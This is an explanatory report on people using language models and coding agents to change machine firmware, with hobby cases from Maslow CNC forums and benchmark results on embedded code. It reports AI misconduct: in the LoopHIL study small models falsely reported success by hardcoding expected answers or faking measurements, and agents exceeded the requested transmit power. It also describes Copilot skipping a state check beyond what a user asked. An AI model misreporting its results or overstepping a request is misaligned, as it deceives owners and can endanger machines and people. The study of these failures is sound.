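# Machine firmware edited with language models: faults, checks and safety when the user cannot read the code

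## What is machine firmware, and what does an edit to it change?

Firmware is the program stored on a device's own chip that directly controls its hardware. In a 3D printer, it keeps the nozzle hot. In a CNC machine, which cuts or shapes material by following a computer program, it turns the motors. The chip is usually a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer that reads sensors and drives motors, heaters or relays. Changing firmware used to require knowing how to write C or C++. A language model can now write the change from a request in plain English, so people who cannot read the code can change it too.

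Machine firmware differs from ordinary software in three ways. Its timing is part of correctness, so an output that arrives a few milliseconds late can be an error even if its value is right. It receives almost no information about the physical world it acts on. A wrong output causes physical movement that an undo command cannot reverse.

A hobby CNC router is a small-scale example of all this. It moves a spinning cutter over a flat bed along three axes, X, Y and Z. Many such machines run Grbl or one of its descendants. Grbl is a free controller program for the cheap Arduino board, and it has to fit into 32 kilobytes of storage and 2 kilobytes of working memory. Terje Io developed grblHAL to run the same core on faster 32-bit chips, and FluidNC does a similar job on the ESP32, which has built-in Wi-Fi.

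### From a line of G-code to a moving tool

Users control these machines with G-code, line-by-line commands such as move, set speed or start the spindle (the motor that turns the cutter). Design software normally generates the G-code. Suppose the tool is at X = 10 and the next line is `G1 X20 F600`.

The parser reads the text first. `G1` means a straight move at a controlled speed, `X20` sets where the move ends, and `F600` sets the speed in units per minute. An earlier command sets the units, `G21` for millimetres or `G20` for inches, and another pair of commands determines whether 20 is a position or a distance. The parser keeps track of these modes, and the same line can produce quite different moves depending on which are active.

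The controller then converts millimetres into motor steps. A stepper motor turns through a small fixed angle for each electrical pulse, and Grbl's configuration manual gives the formula:

steps per mm = (steps per revolution × microsteps) ÷ mm per revolution

If a motor has 200 steps per turn, its driver splits each step into 8 microsteps, and the screw advances 8 mm per turn, the machine needs 200 microsteps per millimetre. The 10 mm move therefore needs 2,000 pulses, one per microstep. At 600 mm per minute, the driver needs a pulse every 500 microseconds.

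A carriage has mass and cannot reach full speed at once. The motion planner sets where it speeds up and slows down, and plans ahead so that braking starts well before a corner (Grbl version 0.9 plans up to 18 motions ahead). The requested speed is therefore a maximum. In an example from the *Introduction* of a thesis on machine control, raising the target speed of a print layer from 100 to 500 mm/s made the job only 14% faster with acceleration capped at 1,000 mm/s².

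The main program cuts the planned move into short segments and places them in a buffer. A timer then triggers an interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the chip pause its current work and run a short urgent routine. This routine works out which motors must step at that instant. For each axis, it adds the axis's step count to a running counter and sends a pulse whenever the counter passes the move's total. In a move of 2,000 steps in X and 1,000 in Y, the X motor steps every time and the Y motor every second time, which keeps the tool on a straight line. Another interrupt ends the pulse about 10 microseconds later. The motor driver, a separate power circuit, turns the pulse into current, the motor turns by one microstep, and the screw pushes the tool 0.005 mm.

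All this depends on the code meeting its deadlines. In *stepper.c*, the Grbl source file that holds the step routine, Jeon and Skogsrud make the buffer large enough for roughly 40 to 50 milliseconds of steps. Nothing in the main program may take longer than that, because if the buffer empties, the routine idles the motors and flags the motion as finished. At Grbl's top rate of 30,000 steps per second, a pulse is due every 33 microseconds. They note in the comments that the interrupts for communication and stepping can already delay each other by a few microseconds, which is harmless unless someone adds another frequent interrupt.

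A new feature can disrupt a machine's motion even if the motion code is unchanged. For example, a display routine that blocks the main program for 100 milliseconds could stop a router's motors in the middle of a cut, while the same delay would make a desktop program feel only slightly slow.

### What the controller can detect, and how it stops

The chain from parser to tool has no feedback, so the position on the user's screen comes from a count of the pulses that the controller has sent. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same arrangement in one of its own controllers, where the software treats the commanded position as the actual one when the machine uses stepper motors. If the cutter jams and the motor stalls, the count continues. If someone enters 400 steps per millimetre where 200 is right, the tool travels twice as far as it should, but the screen still shows the expected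 position.

After power-up, the controller has no valid position until the machine is homed. A limit switch at the end of each axis triggers when the machine reaches that end. In Grbl's default homing cycle, the machine raises Z to clear the workpiece, drives X and Y towards their switches, then moves slowly back and forth around each switch to set the zero point.

Two protections build on these parts. With software travel limits, or soft limits, the controller checks every target against the permitted travel before the move starts. This works only after homing, and only if the travel settings are accurate. With hard limits, the controller halts the motors as soon as the machine presses one of the switches, so abruptly that they have probably lost steps. When either limit is triggered, the controller also shuts off the spindle and enters the alarm state, in which it accepts no motion commands.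 After a reset, the user can home the machine or type `$X`, which lifts the lock without restoring the position. Grbl's developers reserve that command for emergencies, because the tool may not be where the screen shows it.

Feed hold, the pause function, slows the machine's axes to a stop so that the job can resume later. The spindle keeps turning, so a paused router can still injure someone.

The remaining outputs are simpler than the motors but in some ways less tolerant of faults. The chip sets the spindle's speed by switching a pin on and off very fast and varying the share of time it is on. If the maximum speed is set to 24,000 revolutions per minute, the command `S12000` keeps the pin on half the time. On a laser cutter, the same signal sets the beam's power. A 3D printer's firmware switches a heater in much the same way while reading a temperature sensor. These outputs generally keep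 their last value until an instruction changes it, so a program that freezes with the heater on may leave it on.

Many microcontrollers have a watchdog timer for this case, a counter that restarts the chip unless the program resets it at regular intervals. On many chips, the firmware has to switch the timer on. The timer doesn't help if the program keeps resetting it but sends the machine the wrong commands.

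### Four things a user may change

G-code is the outermost layer. A job file can drive the cutter too deep or into a clamp. The planner slows any move that would exceed an axis's maximum speed, and soft limits, when on, keep the machine within its permitted travel. However, settings commands go down the same cable as G-code, so a job file can also change these limits unless the sending software filters those commands out. For example, the line `$20=0` turns off Grbl's soft limits, and they stay off after a power cut.

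A macro is a named, stored sequence of commands that runs at the press of a button or after some event. The original Grbl has no full macros, only two startup lines that run after each power-up or reset (or after homing, if homing is enabled). Its developers warn against putting motion commands there, because the machine would move again after someone had hit the emergency stop and reset it. The later grblHAL can call subroutines from files. In Klipper, a firmware for 3D printers, macros are defined in the configuration file, and Voron Design's *Macros*, a guide for builders of one family of printers, covers a macro that replaces the standard homing routine. A macro can thus change how a machine finds its position, but only with commands that the firmware already offers.

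The configuration file holds the facts about a particular machine, such as pins, travel limits and steps per millimetre. Grbl keeps them as numbered settings and FluidNC as a readable text file. Changing the configuration can disable most of the machine's protections without any edit to the code. According to grblHAL's *Complete Settings Reference*, individual settings can turn off soft limits, hard limits and the requirement to home first, while others invert the signals for the limit switches, safety door, emergency-stop input and spindle output.

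The same setting can also mean opposite things in two closely related programs. In Grbl, `$5=0` suits the limit switches described in its manual, which close when pressed. In grblHAL, `$5=0` is for switches that open when pressed. grblHAL's developers recommend these because a broken wire has the same effect as a press, which makes the design fail-safe, meaning that a fault leads to the safe state. A person or language model that copies the line from one program's manual to a machine running the other reverses the signal.

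A configuration file cannot add behaviour that the compiled program lacks. Firmware projects differ in which options can be changed without rebuilding that program. Grbl keeps some options, including the lock that requires homing at startup, in a source file called `config.h`, so changing them means building the program again. Grbl_ESP32 required a rebuild for any change to the machine's definition. The developers of its successor, FluidNC, want nearly everyone to run the same compiled program and upload only a settings file.

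An edit to the firmware source can change anything the chip controls, including the machine's software protections, because homing, soft limits, the alarm state and the response to a limit switch are all part of the same program. Protections outside the chip's control are unaffected, such as a fuse, a fixed guard or an emergency stop that cuts the power through its own wiring.

Even someone who reads code can struggle to tell what a given chip will do. *How New GCodes Are Authored*, an appendix to the thesis on machine control, traces the command `M3` (spindle on) through Marlin, another popular printer firmware. The compiled firmware includes the command only if a build option enables it, and further options change its effect, so finding the command in the source does not prove that a particular chip has it.

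### From an edited file to a flashed chip

After a source edit, a compiler translates the text into instructions for one type of chip. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it has no information about the machine, so code that starts the spindle on the wrong command can still compile without errors. The new firmware file is then written onto the chip, which is called flashing. Grbl_ESP32's *Compiling with PlatformIO* describes two adjacent buttons, one that only compiles the program and one that compiles it and, if that succeeds, immediately uploads the result to the chip.

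Users can install a standard build without touching the source code. grblHAL's *Firmware Flashing* describes a website where the user picks a chip, a board and optional features, waits 10 to 30 seconds and downloads a finished file. On some boards the user then holds a button during a reset so that the chip accepts new firmware, and a browser page writes the file. Custom changes still require the full set of development tools, which differs from chip to chip.

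Flashing edited firmware may reset the machine's settings to their defaults, so the guide advises saving them first. Grbl_ESP32's *Compiling with Arduino IDE* tells users to program a new chip before plugging it into the controller board, because its earlier firmware could set the pins in a way that damages it. The usual check after flashing is to request the firmware version and the list of settings from the chip. A reply confirms that the program is installed and running, but it doesn't show how the machine will move.

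### What a language model does with the code

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, including source code, to produce text that fits what came before. Given a piece of firmware and a request, it writes the changed lines. In a chat window, the user copies those lines into the right file, then compiles and flashes the firmware. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run tools, read the results and try again, so it does much of this work for the user.

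Suppose a user wants the router to pause when the dust extractor stops. An agent might search the source for the feed hold function, assign a free pin to a sensor, write the code that links the two and compile it. If the compiler returns an error, the agent revises the code and compiles again. With the user's permission, it can also flash the chip, because flashing an ESP32 board takes a single typed command. The agent can also write G-code, macros and configuration files, and a user who asks for a pause may not notice which layer it has changed.

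As the agent works, it receives mostly text, such as compiler messages and the chip's replies. This text does not show whether the carriage stopped, or whether the spindle kept turning afterwards, unless somebody watches the machine and reports it, or connects a sensor or camera that the agent can read. Accepting such code based on what it appears to do, without reading it, is called vibe coding. Reading the code would not help a non-expert decide whether to accept it, since a non-expert here is a user who cannot judge the code by reading it, however skilled they are with the machine.

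## Who changes machine firmware with a language model, and how?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from hobby forums, personal blogs and maker news sites. These sources show how people make the edits, sometimes command by command, but not how many people make them. They probably overrepresent successful edits, since owners who give up have less reason to write about it.

The most detailed record concerns the Maslow, a hobby CNC router for large sheets of material. Four motors wind belts anchored around the work area, pulling the router across the sheet on a sled. According to Maslow CNC's *MaslowCNC Wisdom Manual*, the control software is based on FluidNC and runs on an ESP32.

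### Firmware changes on request

The project's maintainer, who posts as Bar, described his usual routine in *Open Source in the Era of Vibe Coding*, a forum thread from about September and October 2025. Someone reported a bug on the forum. Bar copied it to GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, and assigned it to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. Copilot wrote a fix, and Bar compiled it, tested it and posted the firmware file for others to try. He felt he was mostly passing information along, so he set up MaslowBot, which lets any owner do most of this without him:

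1. The owner opens an issue (a written report) on GitHub that describes what the machine does and what it should do instead.
2. Copilot proposes a change to the firmware.
3. The owner asks the bot for a build, and the bot attaches a finished firmware file.
4. The owner flashes the file and tries it. If the fault remains, the owner describes it again in ordinary words, and Copilot revises the change.
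5. Bar reviews the change before merging it, which means adding it to the official code.

Bar's review comes last. It protects people who install the general release, but the owner who asked for the change may have run it on a real machine before anyone has read it.

In the thread's first serious question, a member asked whether the company would replace parts damaged by AI-written firmware. Ian Abbott, another owner, thought custom builds were at the user's own risk. David Lang, a system administrator who helps review the project's code, said the software risk was low because an owner can reflash a corrupted controller over USB. He added that commands can still break the machine's parts, as they can with the standard firmware. Bar offered to send a new belt to anyone who broke one while trying to improve things, and recommended keeping one hand on the emergency-stop button. None of the three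 discussed injury.

An owner named Ryan called the idea terrible. He argued that if one user fixes one bug and a second user fixes another, neither has both fixes and everyone else has none. He also feared that owners without technical skills would be left with a useless $700 machine. Bar answered that the bot was optional and that regular, vetted releases would continue.

Noreaster, a software engineer with close to 30 years of experience, said that the firmware appeared to have no automated tests and that accepting code from a model made them more necessary. Lang replied that the developers were reviewing all such code extensively by hand, because the AI did the wrong thing, or solved the wrong problem, too often to be trusted. He was also setting up spare boards to load each new build and check that it started and reported the right version, and he planned to add motors later. Bar agreed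 about testing, which he said took 90% of his time on a change. He wanted a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real controller hardware would run routines such as calibration, but thought it would be hard to build for such a complex machine.

Lang's experience shows how much work can follow a plain-English request. He asked Copilot for a feature that would check for new firmware over Wi-Fi and install it. The first attempt stalled, a fresh start went worse, and he returned to the first. When the feature worked, he had not yet checked the main file for code left over from the false starts. After several rounds of cleanup, the machine still did not check the certificate of the server that supplied its firmware, a security hole he included in his list of remaining issues. A user who judged the feature only by whether it installed an update would have had no reason to look for this problem.

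### Three test builds on real machines

Until autumn 2025, anyone who switched off a Maslow had to retract and extend all four belts again afterwards to give the firmware their lengths. In October an owner named Bryan asked for a way round this in *Interstitial Firmware Releases*, a long-running thread for trying builds before general release. Lang pointed him to a build that stored the lengths. Bryan flashed it, switched the machine off and on, and could move it immediately. However, the machine hopped when he told it to move, then drifted back a little. It also started up idle, without the unlock step he was used to.

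Copilot had probably written this build. In September it had opened a proposal for the same feature. According to its notes, the firmware did not allow a direct change from "unknown" to "ready to cut" at startup, so Copilot set the state directly and skipped the check. That change would be consistent with a machine that no longer needs unlocking, although Bryan had asked only to avoid the belt routine.

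The second build dealt with a more dangerous fault, in which a Maslow could run away after losing its Wi-Fi connection. In February 2026, Lang had Copilot investigate possible causes, as he reported in *Interstitial Firmware Releases*. Copilot wrote about 50 kilobytes of findings, identified a couple of subtle bugs and produced new firmware. Abbott tested the firmware on short jobs with no cutting bit fitted. In one round of tests he interrupted the browser's connection, and each time the job ran to the end before he could regain control. He could no longer reproduce the runaway with a later build, and he urged Bar to merge that build quickly.

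Neither man could say exactly why the runaway had stopped. Abbott asked why a new warning light had not come on when he cut the Wi-Fi, and Lang answered that one of Copilot's smaller cleanups might have removed the bug. Lang also said that the change kept the problem from making a stopped machine run away but did not address whatever was triggering it.

Another owner in the same thread then reported a runaway that he could stop only by cutting the power. The log showed that he had entered a jog (a manual move) of 50 while the machine was set to inches. That is 1,270 mm, which would have taken the tool off the board. Without the log, this could easily have been mistaken for a firmware fault.

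In the third case, the belts on Lasse's machine became very tight on firmware 1.18 and 1.19, and calibration ran too close to the anchors. He wrote in *Interstitial Firmware Releases* that MaslowBot had built him a firmware that seemed to relieve the anchor problem but not the tension. He stopped there because he was afraid that plastic parts would break.

In June 2026 a part did break, on a machine running official release 1.21. Lasse wrote in *V1.21 broke a spool and my heart* that he had calibrated the machine despite clicking noises and a lifting sled. After about five minutes of jogging, a motor cog destroyed one of the belt spools. The part cost about $5, but shipping and tariffs would have raised the total to $60 or $70. Bar offered to send one free, and another owner mailed Lasse a spare. Bar could not think of any change since 1.17 that would have this effect, and nobody in the thread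 blamed AI-written code.

The same caution applies to an earlier release, version 1.13. A November 2025 reply in *Interstitial Firmware Releases* called version 1.12 quite stable and said that 1.13, which added many features, had apparently broken some things. The reply did not connect these problems with Copilot.

### A coding agent that flashes firmware and starts cuts

In *Maslow + Claude Code?*, a thread last active in June 2026, Wes gave a model far more of the work. He uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which connects to his Maslow over the network. After he upgraded the firmware from version 1.15 to 1.20, the machine failed at the step that tightens the belts before a cut. He did not attribute that fault to AI. He had Claude Code restore version 1.15.

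The agent first listed what was on the controller and saved copies of the configuration files, the preferences and the web interface. It then sent the old firmware, version 1.15, to the machine. The controller did not start properly until it was power-cycled once. The configuration file was for version 1.20 and did not work with 1.15, so the agent restored one that matched. It retracted, extended and tightened the belts, and read the measurement log to confirm that the controller reported "Ready to Cut". It reviewed the G-code for the next job before Wes pressed play. He ran two cuts in a row, and both came out clean.

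Wes soon let the agent start cuts as well. It had learned the commands from the traffic between his browser and the machine as he clicked the buttons. At first it took the newest toolpath from his downloads folder, checked it for problems, sent it to the Maslow and started cutting automatically. He later made it ask for a few confirmations before cutting. For a new shape, it first cuts a test version 2 mm deep, which he measures before asking for full depth. He usually checks the machine's state in the browser too, but admits he skips this when he feels adventurous.

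When the Maslow crashed twice at the same point in a job, he asked for the last three cuts in a different order, watched an animated preview and ran them again. The job finished, but the new order did not explain why the machine had crashed.

*Heads-up*, a June 2026 post apparently by the same owner, shows that the controller's status can be misleading. The Maslow measures its belts with rotation sensors, unlike the stepper-driven routers described earlier. After he loaded a fresh sheet, the screen showed "Ready To Cut" while one belt was about 15 mm out of position. The message meant only that the belts were tight. He now reads the position error of all four belts before every run. The errors are typically below 0.2 mm on a well-seated machine, and he treats anything more than a fraction of a millimetre as a reason to release and tighten the belts again.

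Lang replied that current firmware compares the belts with the stored anchor positions during tightening and reports an error if they do not fit. The owner had downgraded to 1.15, so he may have given up that check to get his machine working.

### Displays, macros and old printers

The clearest case of someone editing source code without being able to program is David Bloomfield's, which Hackaday reported in April 2025. He wanted to adapt an Arduino Nano-based telemetry screen for the VESC, an open-source motor controller used on electric skateboards and similar vehicles. He had no coding experience, so he asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for more colours, a different data format and a change to how the device saves its data. Bloomfield wrote in the comments that Gemini produced all of the code, after he spent some time directing it and dealing with bugs.

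Hackaday warned that embedded code can have real-world consequences, especially when its user doesn't understand it, but found it hard to imagine much going wrong with a simple display. That seems fair, because the edit did not change the program that drives the motor, though a wrong reading could still mislead a rider.

Macros carry more risk because they move the machine. In *Centriod CNC Macros*, an undated thread among owners of Avid CNC routers, one member says he has almost no coding background and has begun using AI for basic macros. He adds that users must be very careful with the output. Another member, who does program, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for a macro that runs an automatic tool changer on a Centroid controller. He did not yet own the controller and had no way to tell whether the macro was valid.

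A more experienced member glanced at it and called it unworkable. He strongly favours AI tools for ordinary software but advised against them for Centroid macros, which mix G-code with older programming styles and offer models few examples to learn from. His post is undated and concerns one sample, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it does show how much the owner depended on someone else to recognise the fault.

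Some owners of old 3D printers have used coding agents to deal with outdated or unsupported software. *Reviving a 4-Year-Old Ender 3 V2 with Klipper, Mainsail and Claude Code*, by NJannasch, describes a printer that had sat unused since late 2021 with outdated software and a broken Wi-Fi connection. In 2026 the owner moved it to a current setup entirely through Claude Code, which logged in to the printer's computer, read and wrote the files and ran the commands. Fabbaloo's *Could AI-Generated Software Keep Aging 3D Printers Operational?* covers Niklas Barning, who owns a printer from about 2017 whose manufacturer has left the business. He used OpenAI's Codex and recordings of the printer's USB traffic to work around the lack of supported software.

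In April 2026, the blogger jakewalklate was using Claude to find out why a printer's interface kept running out of memory and crashing. Claude identified the network as a possible cause and wrote a script that changed the startup sequence and disabled networking. The script also contained an endless loop, which took up the printer's only processor core. This left the blogger with neither a working screen nor a network connection to undo the change. Claude could not offer a repair, and the blogger searched GitHub for a copy of the original firmware.

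### Software that lets an agent run the machine

An agent can control a machine without changing its firmware. In the thread *AI controlled/assisted CNC*, the owner of a LowRider 3, a router that hobbyists build themselves, connected a coding agent to the controller board by USB. The agent homed the machine, wrote G-code for a square on request and cut the square. The thread has no date, but one of its models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from 2024.

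The agent also helped with maintenance. The owner had been unable to update the board's firmware. The agent searched forums and build instructions, found the method and the right files, and finished the job in minutes. Later, one axis moved a millimetre in the wrong direction during homing. The agent noticed that a limit switch was registering as pressed when it should not have been and asked the owner to check it, and he found a loose wire. If the agent had treated this as a software fault, it might have changed the homing code to work around the faulty signal.

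The owner's plans include a dry run above the material, a confirmation before the spindle starts and a pause when a person comes near. The agent could already cut before he had built any of these features.

Two newer programs offer this kind of control through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to use outside tools. One is a desktop app for the Maslow, which its developer introduced in July 2026 in *I built a desktop app to control my Maslow M4*. It lets Claude or ChatGPT check the machine's status or run actions, but does not change the firmware. The app allows only actions that suit the machine's current calibration state, though its developer had tested it on only one Maslow.

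GCode Sentinel, a program for grblHAL machines still in development, gives agents about 40 tools to move the axes, set the zero point, generate a program, start a job, switch relays and trigger a stop. According to the product page, neither the spindle nor a job starts without an explicit request from the user. By default, GCode Sentinel also removes certain commands that send the tool to positions fixed relative to the machine's origin. A vision model can check a camera image between steps and pause the cycle if, for example, a clamp looks open.

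The same page advertises continuous production with nobody at the machine, although continuous active monitoring is still in development. It also tells buyers to wire a physical emergency stop, because software stops are only a convenience.

Fabbaloo's *LLM Agents Step Into The 3D Printer Control Loop* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that Carnegie Mellon University researchers are trying on 3D printers, in which language models look for defects and change the print settings during a job. The researchers want to reduce waste, and they cite overall failure rates of up to 41.1% for this type of printing, with human error causing about a quarter of the failures.

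### What owners gain, and who checks the change

The benefits in these accounts are practical. Owners got a display they liked, a firmware update they had been unable to complete, and a printer that no longer depended on a defunct company. Wes also no longer needed two design programs, in one of which he could never tell which side of a line the machine would cut. For someone who cannot program, the alternative is often to wait for a volunteer or buy another machine.

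The cases differ more in who checked the result before the machine ran it.

| Layer changed | Case | Check before the machine ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware source | MaslowBot, in *Open Source in the Era of Vibe Coding* | Possibly none for a test build; the maintainer's review for a general release |
| Firmware source | Bloomfield's display, in Hackaday | None described; Bloomfield found bugs by using the display |
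| Firmware version and configuration file | The downgrade by Wes | Backups and checks by the agent |
| Macro | Tool changer, in *Centriod CNC Macros* | Another member rejected it before any use |
| G-code and direct commands | Cuts by Wes | The agent's checks and, later, the owner's confirmations |
| G-code and direct commands | LowRider, in *AI controlled/assisted CNC* | None described |
| Direct commands | GCode Sentinel | The user's explicit request to start, with an optional camera check |

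Of these, only the Maslow project has a regular reviewer who reads the code, and his time is limited. By late October 2025 about 20 proposed changes were waiting, and Bar asked Lang which ones were ready to merge. During the Wi-Fi investigation in February 2026, Bar merged a small homing fix at once because it was easy to understand, then turned to the larger change meant to stop the runaway. Small faults now routinely go to the AI. In *Moving onto 1.20*, a thread from spring 2026, an owner noticed that the help text for a setting gave the wrong default value, and Bar assigned the correction to the AI.

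## How well do current models write firmware?

Owners' accounts show what language models can do with firmware, but not how often they get it right. Researchers measure that by giving several models the same tasks and testing every result. The earliest results no longer describe current models. In *Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models For Embedded System Development and Debugging* (2023), Englhardt, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 fifty times for an Arduino program that reads a motion sensor. Only 16% of the programs worked fully, and another 16% read the sensor but converted its values wrongly. In *EmbedAgent* (2026), Xu, Zhong and colleagues tested models from about early 2025 on 126 simple tasks with parts such as lights, buttons and small motors. The best model solved 55.6% of them. Moving a working Arduino program to ESP-IDF, the ESP32 manufacturer's own development kit,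 was harder, and the best score was 29.4%.

### Programs that compile and then fail

The most detailed results on current models come from *EmbedGym* (2026), by Zhao, Li and colleagues. They built a test environment around emulators, programs that imitate a chip closely enough to run the same firmware file a user would flash. The environment also simulates 41 parts that attach to the chip, such as sensors, displays and buttons, and the wiring between them.

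A coding agent receives a written description of what the device should do and a table showing which part connects to which pin. It writes, compiles and submits a program, which passes only if it meets every check in a hidden test. The test might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button one second later, and check after another second that the display reads 31, an alarm light is on and the chip has sent the right text over its serial connection.

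The 598 tasks are versions of 117 designs, adapted to four chips and three frameworks (ready-made code for working with a chip). Eight models attempted every task under three conditions, which makes 14,352 runs:

1. **Compile.** The agent sees only the compiler's messages.
2. **Run.** The agent can also run its program in the emulator and read the serial log, the text that the program prints.
3. **Interact.** The agent can also change sensor readings, press buttons and inspect pins and displays while the program runs.

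With compiler messages alone, the agents got 99.7% of their programs to compile, but 19.9% of those programs failed the hidden test. Access to the serial log raised the overall pass rate only slightly, from 79.9% to 80.8%. Full interaction raised it to 89.1%, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 98.2%.

One of the tasks shows why the log helped so little. The program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light every second and print both readings. The agent's first version compiled without errors but set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. The log showed zero ultraviolet and plenty of ordinary light, as it would with a working sensor indoors. The fault became visible only when the agent could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1500 and the log still showed zero. The agent then corrected the bit and repeated the test before submitting.

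With the log, agents fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke another 6.1% that had passed with compiler messages alone, because a reading taken at idle can make correct code look wrong. Extra attempts helped little without better feedback. In the 30 steps after the first successful build, the pass rate rose by 4.5 points with compiler messages alone and by 18.2 points with full interaction.

When an owner pastes the controller's messages into a chat after each attempt, the model has roughly what the agents had in the second condition. Pressing each limit switch by hand and reporting the result comes closer to the third condition.

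The scores also varied with the model and the framework. This table gives the share of tasks passed with compiler messages alone, then with full interaction.

| Model | ATmega328P, Arduino framework | ESP32-S3, ESP-IDF | nRF52840, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% → 99% | 91% → 98% | 90% → 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% → 98% | 87% → 99% | 79% → 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 93% → 99% | 92% → 95% | 85% → 93% |
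| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89% → 92% | 65% → 78% | 58% → 71% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 79% → 96% | 54% → 73% | 27% → 51% |

Grbl was written for the Arduino Uno, which uses the ATmega328P chip, but models' high scores on that chip may not carry over to Grbl. The Arduino framework hides most of the chip's details, whereas Grbl's code sets the chip's control registers directly. Zhao and colleagues give explicit register settings as one reason models did worse with ESP-IDF and with Zephyr, a small operating system for microcontrollers.

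GPT-6.1 Sol's lead also calls for caution because Zhao and colleagues used that model to write most of the tasks, hidden tests and reference programs, which may have made the tasks easier for it. Models from two other companies checked the work, and people approved the hardware specifications, but these steps may not have removed any advantage.

Price did not predict reliability well. GPT-6 Luna with full interaction passed 89.0% of the tasks at about a quarter of a cent per task. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, given only compiler messages, did about as well but cost 30 to 70 times as much.

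### Which faults the agents found

Zhao and colleagues traced 309 cases in which an agent failed with compiler messages alone but succeeded after using the simulator. In 33.0% of them, the fault was reversed logic, such as a threshold or a pin that worked the wrong way round. These faults stay hidden while the inputs stay the same. An inverted limit-switch signal on a router is the same kind of fault.

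Another 27.2% were errors in the code that communicates with a part, such as a wrong register address or conversion formula, and agents found these by varying the input. A further 25.6% were errors that appeared while the program ran, which agents fixed over several rounds. Agents found the remaining 14.2% by inspecting outputs that do not appear in the log, including displays, lights and the kind of signal that sets a router's spindle speed.

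Even with full interaction, 501 attempts failed for reasons other than the test setup. In 96.8% of these failures, the agent had used the simulator and changed some inputs. In 43.1%, the fault was visible in the agent's own simulator output, but the agent submitted the program anyway. In 34.9%, the agent had tried only normal inputs and never the case that failed. In 18.8%, it ran out of steps or money.

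An owner learns little when an agent says it has tested a change. A list of the inputs it tried and the output for each would be more useful, although a non-expert may not know which cases are missing.

In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues examined two weaker ways of deciding that a program works. The first accepts any program that compiles, and 29% to 39% of the programs it accepted failed the hardware test, depending on the chip. The second adds lines that print what the program is doing and accepts the program if the printout looks right. Of the programs it accepted, 25% to 38% failed. A printed line such as "motor off" shows that the program reached that line, but the pin that controls the motor may still be on.

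### Results on real hardware

An emulator can be wrong, so Zhao and colleagues took one passing and one failing program for each of 30 tasks and flashed all 60 onto real boards. In 59 cases, the program behaved as it had in the emulator. All 30 passing programs worked, although a sample of 30 cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 10%.

The exception was a compass program that read only two of the sensor's three axes. According to the data sheet, this sensor does not update its readings until the program has read all three, and the emulator behaved the same way. The real board had a compatible copy of the sensor that kept updating regardless, so the faulty program appeared to work. An owner with such a copy might notice the fault only after replacing the sensor with an original.

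*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and ran all its tests on real equipment. Its four tasks involve radio links. The easiest requires a plain signal, and the hardest requires a low-power radio tag whose messages a commercial receiver accepts. A timing error of half a percent is enough to make that receiver reject every message, even though the program compiles and runs.

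Each model did each task once with an ordinary coding agent connected to the hardware, then once with purpose-built tools that supplied measurements, expert notes and an automatic check that named the faulty device. The models completed 13 of 24 runs in the ordinary setup and 19 of 24 with the tools. On the hardest task, only Opus 5.5 succeeded in the ordinary setup, while five of the six models succeeded with the tools. Small differences between models mean little with one run per task in each setup, but the benefit of better measurements matches what Zhao and colleagues found in emulation.

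Shah and colleagues also compared what the models reported with what the hardware had done. In the ordinary setup, 7 of the 11 failed runs ended with a false report of success, all from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. These models had written the expected answer into the program, reported a value that no measurement could produce, or generated the "measurement" in software. With the tools, the same two models made four false reports of success. The larger models also failed at times, but on these four tasks none claimed a result that the hardware check contradicted.

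Agents sometimes completed a task without keeping to the requested settings. When asked for a plain signal, agents in the ordinary setup transmitted at up to 19 decibels above the requested power, or about 80 times as much. With the purpose-built tools, every run used the requested power, because a limit outside the agent's control blocked anything higher. The nearest equivalent on a hobby machine would be a laser that cuts the right shape at the wrong power.

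### Interlocks, timeouts and states

Besides reading sensors correctly, a machine controller has to combine several inputs, remember what has already happened and choose a safe output when information is missing. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, tested this with an emulated ESP32 connected to a simulated process, such as a tank that fills or a chamber that heats up. The firmware's commands change the process, which then sends new readings back to the firmware.

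One of their five tasks is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks a dangerous action unless a safety condition holds. The firmware controls the compressor and the vent of a pressure vessel with a door. The written request sets these rules:

- The vent stays open until the firmware has received a valid reading from both the pressure sensor and the door sensor.
- With the door closed, the firmware raises the pressure when the reading is below 40 and releases it when the reading is above 60. Between these values, it keeps the previous safe output.
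- An open door overrides the pressure rules immediately.
- The firmware never runs the compressor with the vent open.
- It tracks separately whether each sensor's last reading is recent enough to use.

A program that only compares the pressure with 40 and 60 would look right in a simple demonstration but would fail if the door sensor stopped reporting while the pressure sensor kept reporting.

In the main condition, the agent had an hour to write its own tests and to build and run the firmware as often as it liked, but it could submit only once. Hidden tests then checked the submission for behaviour that the request had described, including the less obvious parts, and for nothing else. In the simplest task, which was to write firmware for a tank's pump, these tests checked that the pump kept its state between the two thresholds and stopped when the sensor data was more than a second old.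 An agent that tested only the two thresholds would miss both requirements.

Each model had 15 runs in this condition, three for each task:

| Model | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 14 of 15 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 9 of 15 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 8 of 15 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 of 15 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 15 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 2 of 15 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 of 15 |

These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for gpt-5.4 runs from 70% to 99%, and the order of models with similar scores could easily change. On the pressure vessel, gpt-5.4 passed all three runs and qwen3.5-27B passed two. gpt-5.4's only failed run was on the hardest task, a filtering sequence with timed stages that has to restart correctly after a disturbance. No other model passed that task in any run. The OpenAI models here are older than those Zhao and colleagues tested, so the scores probably understate what current models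 can do.

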